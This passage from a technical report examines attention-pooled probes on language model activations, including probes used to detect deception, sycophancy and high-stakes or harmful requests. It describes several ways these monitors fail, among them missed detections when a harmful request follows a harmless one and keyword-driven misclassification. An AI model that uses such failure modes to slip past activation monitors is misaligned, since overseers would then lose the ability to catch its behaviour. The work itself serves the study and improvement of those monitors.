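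Evidence from different layers is harder to interpret. On the medium MAE, the attention probe gained 7.9 points at the final layer and 23.8 at layer 6 of 12. The patches at layer 6 may already hold information that the model has not yet collected in the [CLS] vector, in which case the gain comes from access to that information. Alternatively, the attention probe may be doing some of the computation that later layers would otherwise do.

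### How much can surface cues explain in text?

Finke and colleagues came closest to testing this with learned pooling on language models. They trained their probes for a story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature on a model with 35 million parameters and on two altered versions of it, one with its attention removed and one with all its learned weights replaced by random ones. The probes appear to have used the unnormalised weighted average that worked best in their comparison of pooling rules, so these were not softmax attention probes.

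Without the model's attention, each activation depends only on its own token, and every occurrence of a word contributes the same amount to the total, so the probe becomes a word-count classifier. It still kept 50% to 80% of the original relative accuracy, so a large part of these labels can be predicted from the words in a story. That is plausible for topics such as dinosaurs or pirates, but less so for a narrative feature such as an unreliable narrator.

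With the fully random model, the probes kept about 40% of their performance, which is well above chance. Guessing among the 48 topics would be right about 2% of the time. GPT-4o-mini identified 49% of the topics, and the probes on all but the smallest model did better. If the 40% figure holds for topics, the probe on the random model was right at least 20% of the time.

The remaining gap shows that training produced representations that help predict these labels. Some of this benefit must come from context, because removing attention reduced the probes' relative accuracy by 20% to 50%. This drop may overstate the role of context, though, because the later layers were never trained to work without attention. Probes near the first layers of the larger models also did about 30% worse, so features close to the words can again account for most of the accuracy.

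But these controls measure the accuracy of one type of probe, not its gain over mean pooling. Suppose learned pooling beats the mean by 10 points on the intact model. If it still leads by 8 points without the model's attention, most of the gain comes from search, but if the lead disappears, the gain depends on contextual information. Finke and colleagues compared pooling rules and altered models, but they don't report how each rule performed on each model.

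Surface cues can also determine how a probe classifies individual examples in much larger models. McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples that a word-count classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Their attention probe still classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe classified the message as low-stakes. This example shows that the probe relied on a word, but not that the query caused this, because a mean-pooled probe might make the same mistake.

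It seems that word identity can still be read from activations well above the embedding layer, so a keyword rule can work there too. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) compared probes for linguistic properties with control probes whose labels depended only on the word. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, the control labels were easier to predict at every stage of the language model's training.

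Pooling also gives a probe access to surface information that a last-token probe may lack. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows this in models that answer questions about video. The embedding at the final position is the same in every condition, so a probe on it scores exactly 0.500. Pooled image embeddings can distinguish the conditions because they contain visual features of the different frames. Part of the gain from replacing the last token with attention pooling may therefore come from information that was already in the input, and measuring that part requires a pooled embedding-layer baseline.

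A literature search found no study that runs control tasks, embedding-layer baselines or random models on both attention and mean-pooled probes for a language model. Voita and Titov used a randomised ELMo with attention pooling, but only over marked phrases. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels for probes on 13 language models, and average accuracy fell to 0.332 on a three-class task. That is about chance, but a probe that only detected keywords would also fall to chance under this control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has more informative controls, and all 50 of its main probes beat the control that shuffled labels within each position. However, those probes read single activations, so they can't show why learned weighting helps.

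## Do the weights explain the probe's decision?

Attention weights alone don't explain a probe's decision, because a weight shows how much a token counts but not which class the token supports. In a linear attention probe with one head, the weights and token scores together show exactly how the probe calculated its final score, but they explain only that calculation. A token's activation can carry information from earlier words, so its contribution to the score may not come from the word at that position.

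### Exact contributions

The score is f = a_1 s_1 + … + a_n s_n, so token j contributes a_j s_j. In the four-token example, the third token has a weight of 0.87 and a score of 4, so it contributes 3.48. Each of the others contributes −0.043, which brings the total to 3.35. The weight alone doesn't determine the sign or size of a token's contribution, since a token with the same weight would contribute nothing if it scored 0 and −3.48 if it scored −4.

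Even the sign of a_j s_j can be arbitrary. Suppose some direction has the same nonzero dot product with every activation. Adding a multiple of it to v can raise every token score by 2, and lowering the constant b by 2 then leaves every prediction unchanged. But a token that scored −1 now scores 1, so its contribution changes sign.

Measuring each score from the decision threshold solves this problem. If the probe flags a text when f + b is above zero, the contribution of token j to the decision is

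a_j (s_j + b)

These contributions add up to f + b because the weights sum to one, and the contributions stay the same when v and b change together in this way. A threshold other than zero has to be subtracted from b first.

### What happens when a token is dropped?

Another way to measure a token's importance is to drop it from the pool and compute the score again. The other logits don't change, so the remaining weights keep their proportions. They add up to 1 − a_j, and dividing by that total makes them sum to one again:

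f_(−j) = (f − a_j s_j) / (1 − a_j)

Subtracting f gives the change in the score:

f_(−j) − f = a_j (f − s_j) / (1 − a_j)

Dropping the third token of the example changes the score by 0.87 × (3.35 − 4) / 0.13 = −4.35. The score falls from 3.35 to −1 because the remaining tokens all score −1. Dropping one of the other tokens raises the score by 0.20.

A token can have most of the weight and still make no difference when dropped. The table shows a text of three tokens with a score of f = 1.

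| Token | Weight | Token score | Contribution a_j s_j | Change in f if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The first token has 60% of the weight, but its score equals f, which is 1. The weighted average of the other tokens' scores is therefore also 1, so dropping the first token alone leaves f unchanged. The token is still relevant to the decision because, with b = 0, dropping only the second token leaves a positive score of 0.5, while dropping both leaves −1.

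The formula also gives the smallest set of tokens whose removal reverses a decision. After any removal, the probe still flags the text if the remaining values of a_j (s_j + b) add up to more than zero, because dividing by the remaining weight can't change the sign. Removing tokens in descending order of a_j (s_j + b) until the sum is no longer positive therefore reverses a positive decision with the fewest removals.

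Dropping a token from the pool is different from deleting a word from the text. When McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency" from a harmless message, the language model computed new activations for every later token, and the formula can't predict the effect of those new activations.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The idea that attention weights explain a classifier's output is older than attention probes. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) used learned weights to classify collections of items labeled only as a whole. It argued that high weights should ideally mark the items responsible for a positive label, but acknowledged that the weights were only a proxy for item scores.

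Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on text. Most of their classifiers used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions, so the vector at each position can depend on every word. An attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer classified the result. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. These measures included the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in the output after deleting the word (leave-one-out).

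The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the weights and these measures. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The simple encoder processes each word separately before the attention layer.

| Texts | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
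| Hospital summaries, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital summaries, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The weights agreed much better with the gradients when the encoder didn't mix words. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the weaker agreement, because each vector it produces may reflect the whole text, while a heatmap displays that vector's weight on a single word. This objection applies fully to an attention probe, whose activations come from a language model that mixes information across tokens in many layers. It challenges explanations in terms of words, but the contribution of each position is still exact.

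In the second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by at most 0.01. They often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative film review, the classifier gave high weight to "waste". Moving the weight to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

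The probe's formula shows when this is possible. In the three-token text above, putting all the weight on the first token gives a score of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. In the four-token example, the third token must have a weight of 0.87 to produce a score of 3.35, because all the others score −1. The second example fits an exception in Jain and Wallace's results. For patients with diabetes, moving the weights usually did change the prediction, and Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these patients' summaries are strong evidence by themselves.

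### How free are the weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search chose the weights freely and separately for each text, whereas a real classifier computes them with parameters shared across all texts. They also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Their first objection applies to probes as well. For a single text, some query can produce almost any set of positive weights if the text has no more tokens than an activation has entries and the activations are linearly independent, because the n equations that q must satisfy to give the desired logits then have a solution. But the training set of McKenzie and colleagues has well over 100,000 tokens, and one query of 8,192 numbers must set all their weights. Finding alternative weights for one text is therefore little evidence that another query would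 work equally well on the whole training set.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal, to see whether the classifier needed attention at all.
- They trained the classifier from eight random starts, to measure how much the weights normally vary.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights helped it.
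- They trained an adversary, a complete second classifier, to match the original's predictions with different weights.

The table shows F1 scores from three of these tests.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
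| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two further datasets, one of news articles and one of newsgroup posts, learned weights improved F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both because there is little point in explaining a decision by weights the classifier doesn't need. The same check is easy to run on a probe. If a mean-pooled probe classifies equally well, the learned weights probably aren't needed for the classification.

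The adversary matched the original predictions. On IMDb, it reached an F1 of 0.905, with an average distance of 0.615 between its weights and the original ones, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a model can predict accurately with very different weights. But the original weights guided the simpler network well, while the adversary's usually guided it poorly. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that models do learn something meaningful about which words matter from ordinary training.

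I think the evidence supports that conclusion, but Jain and Wallace asked a different question. Weights can help a second classifier without showing how the first one reached a particular decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves caution against treating the weights as the only faithful account of a classifier's reasoning.

Their adversary would be a useful test for a probe. Because the activations are frozen, the probe's adversary could change only q, v and b, whereas the BiLSTM adversary could also move information between positions. If the probe's adversary still matched the original scores with very different attention weights, the original attention weights would be a weak basis for claims about where the evidence is.

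### Do high weights identify the tokens behind a decision?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used the same operation as the token-removal formula. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the final classifier, without changing the vectors that the weights multiply. This tests only the attention layer and what follows it, so it avoids the main difficulty with deleting words.

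They first compared the effect of removing the highest-weighted item with that of removing a random one. In classifiers that weight the sentences of a document, removing the highest-weighted sentence usually changed the output more. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This could be because the evidence was spread over several sentences.

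Next they removed items one at a time until the decision changed, following several rankings. For a yes-or-no probe with a positive decision, three of these rankings correspond to quantities from the formula:

| Ranking used by Serrano and Smith | Equivalent in a probe |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | a_j |
| Gradient of the decision with respect to the weight | s_j |
| Gradient times weight | a_j s_j |

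In every classifier whose encoder mixed information between words, removing words in gradient order reversed the decision sooner than removing them in weight order in some texts, and later in others, but the first group was at least 1.6 times as large. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often required slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone. The formula for a probe supports this result more strongly, because sorting by a_j (s_j + b) is optimal and gives the same ranking as a_j s_j when b is zero.

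Serrano and Smith used these rankings because checking every possible subset would have taken too long. But their final layer was linear, so sorting the items once for each competing class should have found the smallest set exactly. A single-head linear probe needs only one sort, so this objection to attention weights is easy to avoid.

A harder problem is that the smallest set may be too large to read. Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the items to change the decision when the encoder was recurrent, fewer when it combined only neighbouring words, and far fewer when it combined none. They suggest that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions. A language model can do the same, so a probe's decision may depend on hundreds of positions even if the evidence came from a single word.

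### What did later work add?

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier much closer to an attention probe. It has one attention layer and a linear readout, and its query comes from a special token that is the same in every text. In this report's notation, with a single head, their gradient becomes

∂f/∂x_j = a_j v + a_j (s_j − f) q

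The first term is the activation's effect on the token's score, and the second is its effect on the token's weight. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, which leaves out the second term.

Lopardo and colleagues also studied LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts whose words are all different, they proved that LIME gives word j approximately

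1.5 × (a_j s_j − a_j′ s_j′)

where a_j′ and s_j′ are the weight and score that a placeholder would have at the same position. LIME therefore recovers something close to the contribution, including its sign. In one of their examples, the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word in a text, while the other methods disagreed and LIME marked "questionable" as negative evidence.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME applied to a probe on a language model, because removing a word also changes the activations of later tokens. But the formula for contributions still applies, and computing it for a probe requires no approximation.

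Lopardo and colleagues also review studies in which a transformer performs well even though the attention in one layer is nearly random, because other parts of the network can compensate. This is less of a concern for an attention probe because the language model is frozen, so only v and b can compensate for a poor query.

A related problem arises in classifying microscope slides of tissue. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that when a classifier has non-linear layers, parts of a slide with low weights can still contribute substantially. Additive classifiers avoid this. They multiply each part's vector by its weight, classify each weighted vector separately and then combine the results, so each part has its own contribution for or against a class (*Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*,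 2024). A linear attention probe already has this additive form.

Even then, *ReaMIL* (2026) argues, the highest-weighted parts may be redundant or may not be enough to produce the same decision alone, and the other parts may contain enough evidence without them. Scoring the highest-weighted tokens and the remaining tokens separately tests this for a probe. In the three-token text, the first token alone scores 1 and the other two together also score 1, so the first token is sufficient for a positive decision but not necessary.

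An exact explanation may still be of little use to its reader. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether showing people attention weights increased their trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where the weights correlated well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation. This is a reason for caution about showing heatmaps to human reviewers, but trust is a poor measure of an explanation's accuracy, since a misleading explanation can also increase it.

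### Can different probes give different explanations?

Two probes can have different queries and identical attention weights. If a vector r has the same dot product with every token's activation in a text, adding r to the query q shifts all the logits equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. It can therefore be misleading to compare two queries by the angle between them, or to look for words whose activations resemble q.

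Training doesn't remove such a component, because plain gradient descent never changes the part of q that affects all tokens equally. A query that starts at zero never acquires this part, and a randomly initialised one keeps it unless weight decay shrinks it. Subtracting the average logit within each text before comparing logits avoids the problem.

The weights can also differ between equally accurate probes. Suppose two tokens always appear together and both score 4. One probe could give them weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.8, without changing the text score. Heatmaps of the two probes' weights would highlight different tokens, but adding up the contributions of both tokens gives the same explanation for each probe.

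How much the weights vary between training runs seems to depend on the data. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight runs, the weights on short film reviews were surprisingly stable, while those for patients without diabetes varied considerably. This is plausible, because a probe or classifier trained to detect signs of a disease has no particular place to put its weight when there are none. Their BiLSTM could also learn different vectors in each run, so a probe on frozen activations may be more stable.

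Averaging can hide variation between training runs. The weights Bajwa and Poesio display, including the 0.38 on the word that repeats the user's belief, are averages over three runs. All three probes may have given that word about 0.38, or one may have given it 0.90 and the other two 0.12. Multiplying the average weight by the average token score also doesn't give the average contribution, so each run's contributions have to be computed before averaging.

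Several theoretical studies explain why the weights are still often informative. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) finds that recurrent translation models first learn which words tend to occur together in the two languages, and this knowledge then guides the attention. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) studies a classifier with separate query and readout vectors. The query starts near zero and aligns with the signal within a few training steps.

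*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) shows that a one-layer classifier learns to select tokens that are more common in one class than in the other. Evidence for either class can attract attention, so a token's weight doesn't show which class it supports. The classifier can also select misleading words, because a word that just happens to accompany the label in the training data is correlated with it too. The model in this study learns its token vectors during training, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a probe on frozen activations.

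### Several heads and extra layers

With several heads, a token has several weights, and no single one of them is its importance. Its contribution is the sum over heads:

contribution of token j = Σ_h a_(h,j) (v_h·x_j)

Suppose a token has a weight of 0.9 in each of two heads, but scores 2 in one and −2 in the other. Its contributions of 1.8 and −1.8 cancel, but a heatmap of the average or largest weight across heads would show it as the most important token in the text. Adding up the signed contributions across heads avoids this problem.

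The effect of dropping a token also remains exact, provided the calculation is done separately for each head:

change in f = Σ_h a_(h,j) (f_h − s_(h,j)) / (1 − a_(h,j))

Here f_h is the score of head h before the heads' scores are added. Finding the smallest set that reverses a decision becomes harder because each head divides by its own remaining weight, so a single ranking no longer works for all of them.

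Extra heads also make each head harder to summarise, since the weights in EleutherAI's probes generally became more even as heads were added. The entropy ratio that measures this evenness can be converted into an effective number of tokens:

effective number = exp(H) = n^(H / ln n)

With 100 tokens, a ratio of 0.5 is equivalent to equal weight on 10 tokens, and a ratio of 0.8 to equal weight on about 40. EleutherAI found that the ratio depends strongly on the dataset, so no single value is typical. Extra heads improved accuracy on the MOSAIC datasets, so the more accurate probes there tended to be harder to explain with a short list of tokens.

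Entropy measures only how the weight is spread. A head can divide its weight over 40 tokens while one high score provides nearly all the evidence, or put its weight on one token whose score is close to zero. The entropy of a_j alone therefore can't show how much evidence each token provides.

Kramár and colleagues apply a small neural network to each token separately before the attention. The token contributions still add up exactly to the score, but explaining why a token scored highly also requires explaining the network. If the network comes after the pooling, as in the edge-probing classifier of Tenney and colleagues, the score is no longer a sum of separate token contributions.

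### Reading a probe's heatmap

McKenzie and colleagues plot both q·x_j and v·x_j for every token, which avoids the common mistake of plotting only the attention weights. In a request about money laundering, "money" and "launder" have high values for both, and the probe classifies the text as high-stakes. In the earlier "jammer" example, a heatmap of the weights alone would highlight "research" and "purposes" without showing that they lower the score.

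The plotted attention values are logits, not weights, so they don't show each token's share, and multiplying the two plotted numbers doesn't give the token's contribution to the decision. A third plot of a_j (s_j + b) would show how much each position added to or subtracted from the decision.

On a dataset of short biographies, EleutherAI's single-head probe gave high weight to gender-related words. If the task is to predict someone's occupation, this is a good reason to check for stereotyping. But the probe has one value vector per class, so the same word can raise the score for one occupation and lower it for another. Seeing how a word affected the prediction therefore requires its contribution to each class's score, not just its attention weight.

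The attention weights also can't show whether Bajwa and Poesio's probe detects sycophancy or merely agreement, because a probe for either would have to give weight to the final answer. Token scores would distinguish the two on examples where the user is right and the assistant honestly agrees.

Contributions can also help to diagnose a missed detection. McKenzie and colleagues found that a harmful request could get a lower score when it followed a harmless one, as in a prompt that asked for a Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people. Let A be the total weight on the harmful part, and let s_harm and s_safe be the weighted average token scores of the two parts. Then

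f = A s_harm + (1 − A) s_safe

If A is small and s_harm is high, the harmless request has diluted the evidence, and a method that weights tokens within short windows should help. If s_harm is low, changing how the probe combines the tokens is unlikely to be enough.

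## Do the weights show where the model holds the information?

A high attention weight shows that a position counts in the probe's calculation, but not that the language model holds the concept there or uses it there. The probe reads activations the model has already computed, so the probe's weights don't affect the model's answer. Weights have helped researchers spot possible shortcuts, but confirming one takes an experiment that changes the text or the activations.

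### Three claims about one position

Suppose a probe for dangerous requests puts most of its weight on the word "malware". A reader of the heatmap might conclude any of the following:

- **Reliance:** the probe's score depends on the activation at that position.
- **Holding:** that activation represents the danger of the request in a form that a linear probe can read.
- **Use:** the model's own answer depends on information about the danger that later layers take from that position.

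The probe's formula gives each position's exact contribution to the score, which is enough to determine how much the probe relies on that position. To test whether the position holds the information, a probe must be trained on that position alone, with controls for word identity. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention on the model.

The probe may rely on the activation at "malware" even if that activation represents only the word, which often appears in dangerous requests, and not the danger itself. The probe may also give a low weight to a position that does represent the danger. If the activations at "malware" and at the full stop ending the request represent the danger equally well, the probe can ignore one of them without losing accuracy.

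The model may hold information without using it, because later layers may never read it. The clearest case is the output of a decoder's last layer, where no attention heads remain to carry anything from earlier positions to the final one. The activations at those earlier positions can't affect the next word, however well a probe can read them.

### How much of a word is left in its activation?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how well the activation at each position still identifies the input token there. They passed 408 short texts through BERT, a 12-layer model, and fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the input embeddings. For each activation, they picked the token from the same text whose embedding was nearest to the map's output. At the last layer, this method identified 93% of the tokens correctly.

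They also used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token influenced each activation. The median share from a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be 1.7%, about a sixth of the own token's share after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the position's own at 30% of positions. Nearly nine tenths of the influence after the last layer came from other tokens, mostly close neighbours, and a heatmap that assigns a position's whole weight to its own token doesn't show this.

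For decoder models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a more extreme result, that two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The activation varies so smoothly with the model's parameters that two texts can produce the same one only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values, which ordinary training almost never reaches. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two texts produced the same activation.

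In a decoder, the activation at any token is the last-token activation of the text up to that point. By this theorem, the activation at every position after "malware" therefore identifies the whole text so far, including that word. This supports an assumption in Pimentel and colleagues' argument, that activations contain as much information as the text. Nikolaou and colleagues can efficiently reconstruct a text from the activations at all its positions, but they leave an efficient method for the last activation alone to future work. Asking where the information is becomes trivial unless the answer depends on what a reader can extract. For a linear probe, the useful question is where the concept is linearly readable.

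### Copies and correlates

A model may hold the same information at several positions and use more than one of them. Tigges and colleagues tested this with stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation, and Pythia-2.8B predicts how one of them feels. The researchers used activation patching, replacing part of the model's internal computation on one story with the corresponding part from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model's heads would weight each position as before.

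| What they replaced | Change in the model's preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The comma mattered about as much as all the words before it. Punctuation became more important with distance. When the preference ended in a full stop, patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase if the next sentence followed immediately, and 1.15 times the effect if 22 tokens of irrelevant text came in between.

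If the preference is linearly readable at both places, an attention probe could be equally accurate with all its weight on the words or all of it on the comma. Either heatmap would miss about half of what drives the model's answer. Varre and colleagues showed that training a simplified attention layer tends to favour whichever token scores higher at the start, so the probe's choice may depend on its random initialization.

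A probe can also rely on something that only accompanies its target. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and asked whether probes for the final answer might be reading the word the model is about to write. They used puzzles with several candidate answers and selected cases where the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one.

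At the token just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a small probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. A probe of the same design, trained to identify the final answer at the same position, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to decode only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% at sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before.

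An attention probe trained to predict final answers could therefore put its weight just before the answer appears in the text. Those weights would show where the model is about to name an answer, which may be long after it settled on one. This is a risk rather than a general rule. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, an attention-based probe with access to all the reasoning predicted the final answer much better than the next answer mentioned. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the result. They also tried causal interventions, but these failed the study's own validity checks.

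*Reasoning Theater* gives another reason not to treat a probe's predictions as a record of when a model decides. Attention probes predicted the final answers of two large reasoning models from partial reasoning, while linear probes on single activations stayed near chance. The paper suggests that the answer is readable only at certain tokens, which pooling can find. But sudden changes in the probe's prediction were not consistently related to visible turning points in the reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered its reasoning about twice as often after such a change as at other times. This pattern disappeared on harder science questions, and in GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the changes.

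### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on a task with a known formula. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model must report the digit at position D when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at position 0. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly. At the token that states D, a linear probe recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96. This result is consistent with the model computing the quotient there and passing it on to the answer, but doesn't establish it.

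To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions read from that token with the corresponding vectors from another problem. If the answer depended on the quotient at that token, changing N, B or D should change the answer. No answers changed when the other problem differed only in N or only in B, but 99.84% switched to the other problem's answer when it differed only in D. The answer positions took only D from the token, even though the quotient was there too. An attention probe for the quotient could therefore correctly put its weight on this token even though the model doesn't use the quotient there.

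*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that a vision transformer trained to count objects didn't always use the information that linear probes could read most easily. In the last layers, probes could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same patches, yet replacing their activations could change the answer from one object to two. So a probe could favour positions that no longer affect the answer and miss others that do. The images were simple arrangements of squares and rectangles, and the replacement tests covered only 20 image pairs.

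Before attention probes were introduced, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is to the model's task.

Even a model's own attention weights can be misleading. When a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT), different attention weights can produce the same output. After Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that can't affect a head's output, BERT's middle layers no longer showed a peak in attention to the token that separates two sentences.

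### What have the weights revealed?

The high weights on gender-related words in EleutherAI's biography probe point to a possible shortcut in the data. If most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men, a probe can predict occupations more accurately by using gender.

But the weights alone don't prove that the probe uses gender. In a biography, "she" refers to the person described, and that token may hold facts the model has gathered about her work. Tigges and colleagues saw something similar in their stories, where heads wrote a character's preferences to a later repetition of the character's name. Swapping the gendered words throughout a biography would distinguish the two explanations. If the predicted occupation changes, the probe relies on gender. Otherwise, it may be reading other facts about the person that the model stored at the pronoun.

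Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probe put 0.38 of its weight on the word that repeated the user's belief. That position was useful for the probe, but the weight doesn't show that the model represents sycophancy there, because a probe for mere agreement would also put weight on that word. It also doesn't show that other positions lack the information, since probes that read only the last token did about equally well.

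McKenzie and colleagues provide better evidence with the harmless food-delivery message, which their probe stopped classifying as high-stakes once they deleted "emergency". A weight on that word would apply to an activation that also reflects the words before it. The deletion left the rest of the text unchanged, so the change in classification must have come from the word's presence. That change also includes any influence the word had through the activations of later tokens, which would appear at those tokens in a heatmap.

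The edit doesn't show at which position the probe picked up the word's influence, and one example can't show how often this happens. Deleting other words of similar importance to the sentence would show whether the classification was close to the threshold. Most importantly, the edit tested only the probe. The model may also have represented the original message as more serious, in which case the probe accurately reflected the model's mistake.

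### What does steering test?

Bajwa and Poesio intervened on Llama-3.1-8B by adding an attention probe's value vector v to its activations while it read a transcript without the target behaviour. They then asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether the behaviour was present. They compared v with the difference between the two classes' average activations, using mean pooling.

In the table, 0 means that the model's yes-or-no judgement didn't change, and 1 means that it changed by the normal gap between transcripts without the behaviour and transcripts with it. Both vectors have a strength of 1, enough to move the average activation of one class to that of the other. The last column comes from a separate test in which another language model rated the steered model's own replies for the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

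| Test set | Judgement, difference of means | Judgement, attention probe | Rated behaviour, attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, training source | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not measured |
| Deception, identical replies | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.12 → 2.25 |
| Deception, different replies | 0.13 | 0.09 | 6.71 → 7.75 |
| High stakes, training source | 1.54 | 1.30 | 4.08 → 4.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.67 → 1.71 |
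| Sycophancy, training source | −0.53 | 0.36 | 1.08 → 1.04 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92 | 0.54 | 1.04 → 1.00 |

The attention probe's vector moved the model's judgement most for sycophancy, but for deception and high stakes it had less effect than the difference of means. The negative sycophancy scores are outliers. Even at double strength, the difference of means reached 0.68 and 0.40, compared with 0.81 and 0.77 for the attention probe.

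The model's behaviour hardly changed. The largest change in the table is about one point, and each rating averages only 24 replies. The difference of means raised the sycophancy ratings to 9.71 and 9.42 at a strength of 1, but the replies became barely coherent. It worked most clearly on high-stakes messages from the training source, where double strength raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54. The attention probe's vector raised it to 5.29.

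None of this tests the attention weights, because the researchers added the same vector to every token of the transcript. Adding c·v to every activation changes the logits and token scores as follows:

q·(x_j + c·v) = u_j + c (q·v)

v·(x_j + c·v) = s_j + c (v·v)

Adding the same vector at every position raises every logit by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. The probe would then give every token the same weight as before at the layer where the vector is added. The experiment tests whether the direction v affects the model, and treats high-weight and low-weight positions alike.

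The query can matter indirectly because it determines which activations v learns from. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that v worked best for sycophancy because the probe had learned from the answer word, while averaging diluted the other vectors with the shared opening of each reply. This is plausible, but they didn't make the obvious comparison of steering with a vector learned at the last token. If that vector worked equally well, a fixed rule that reads the right position would be enough. The vectors used to steer sycophancy also came from probes retrained at layers 6 to 10, whereas the weight of 0.38 came from a probe at layer 19.

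### How could an experiment test the positions?

A sound test would change the model's activations at positions with high and low weights and compare the effects on the model's own output. It could use pairs of texts of equal length that differ in the concept, such as a dangerous request and a harmless one, and proceed as follows:

1. Train the attention probe and rank the positions in each text by weight.
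2. Choose a group of high-weight positions and an equally large group of low-weight ones, matched for type of token and distance from the end.
3. Replace the activations of one group with those from the paired text, at the layer where the probe reads them.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure the change in the model's output, such as its probability of refusing.
5. Repeat with the other group, then with all positions together.

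If replacing the high-weight group changes the output more than replacing the other group, the weights help locate the information the model uses. If the effects are similar, the model probably uses information from both groups, as with the words and the comma in Tigges and colleagues' stories. If replacing all positions has no effect, the layer may be too late, or the model may not use the concept for that output. It would also be worthwhile to rank positions by contribution as well as by weight.

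Patching one copy of the information leaves the others in place, so the experiment should also patch everything except the chosen group. Tigges and colleagues did this by patching the words while leaving the commas unchanged.

Replacing a whole activation also changes much that has nothing to do with the probe's concept. A narrower patch changes only the component along v. If s_j* is the token score at the same position in the paired text, the patched activation is

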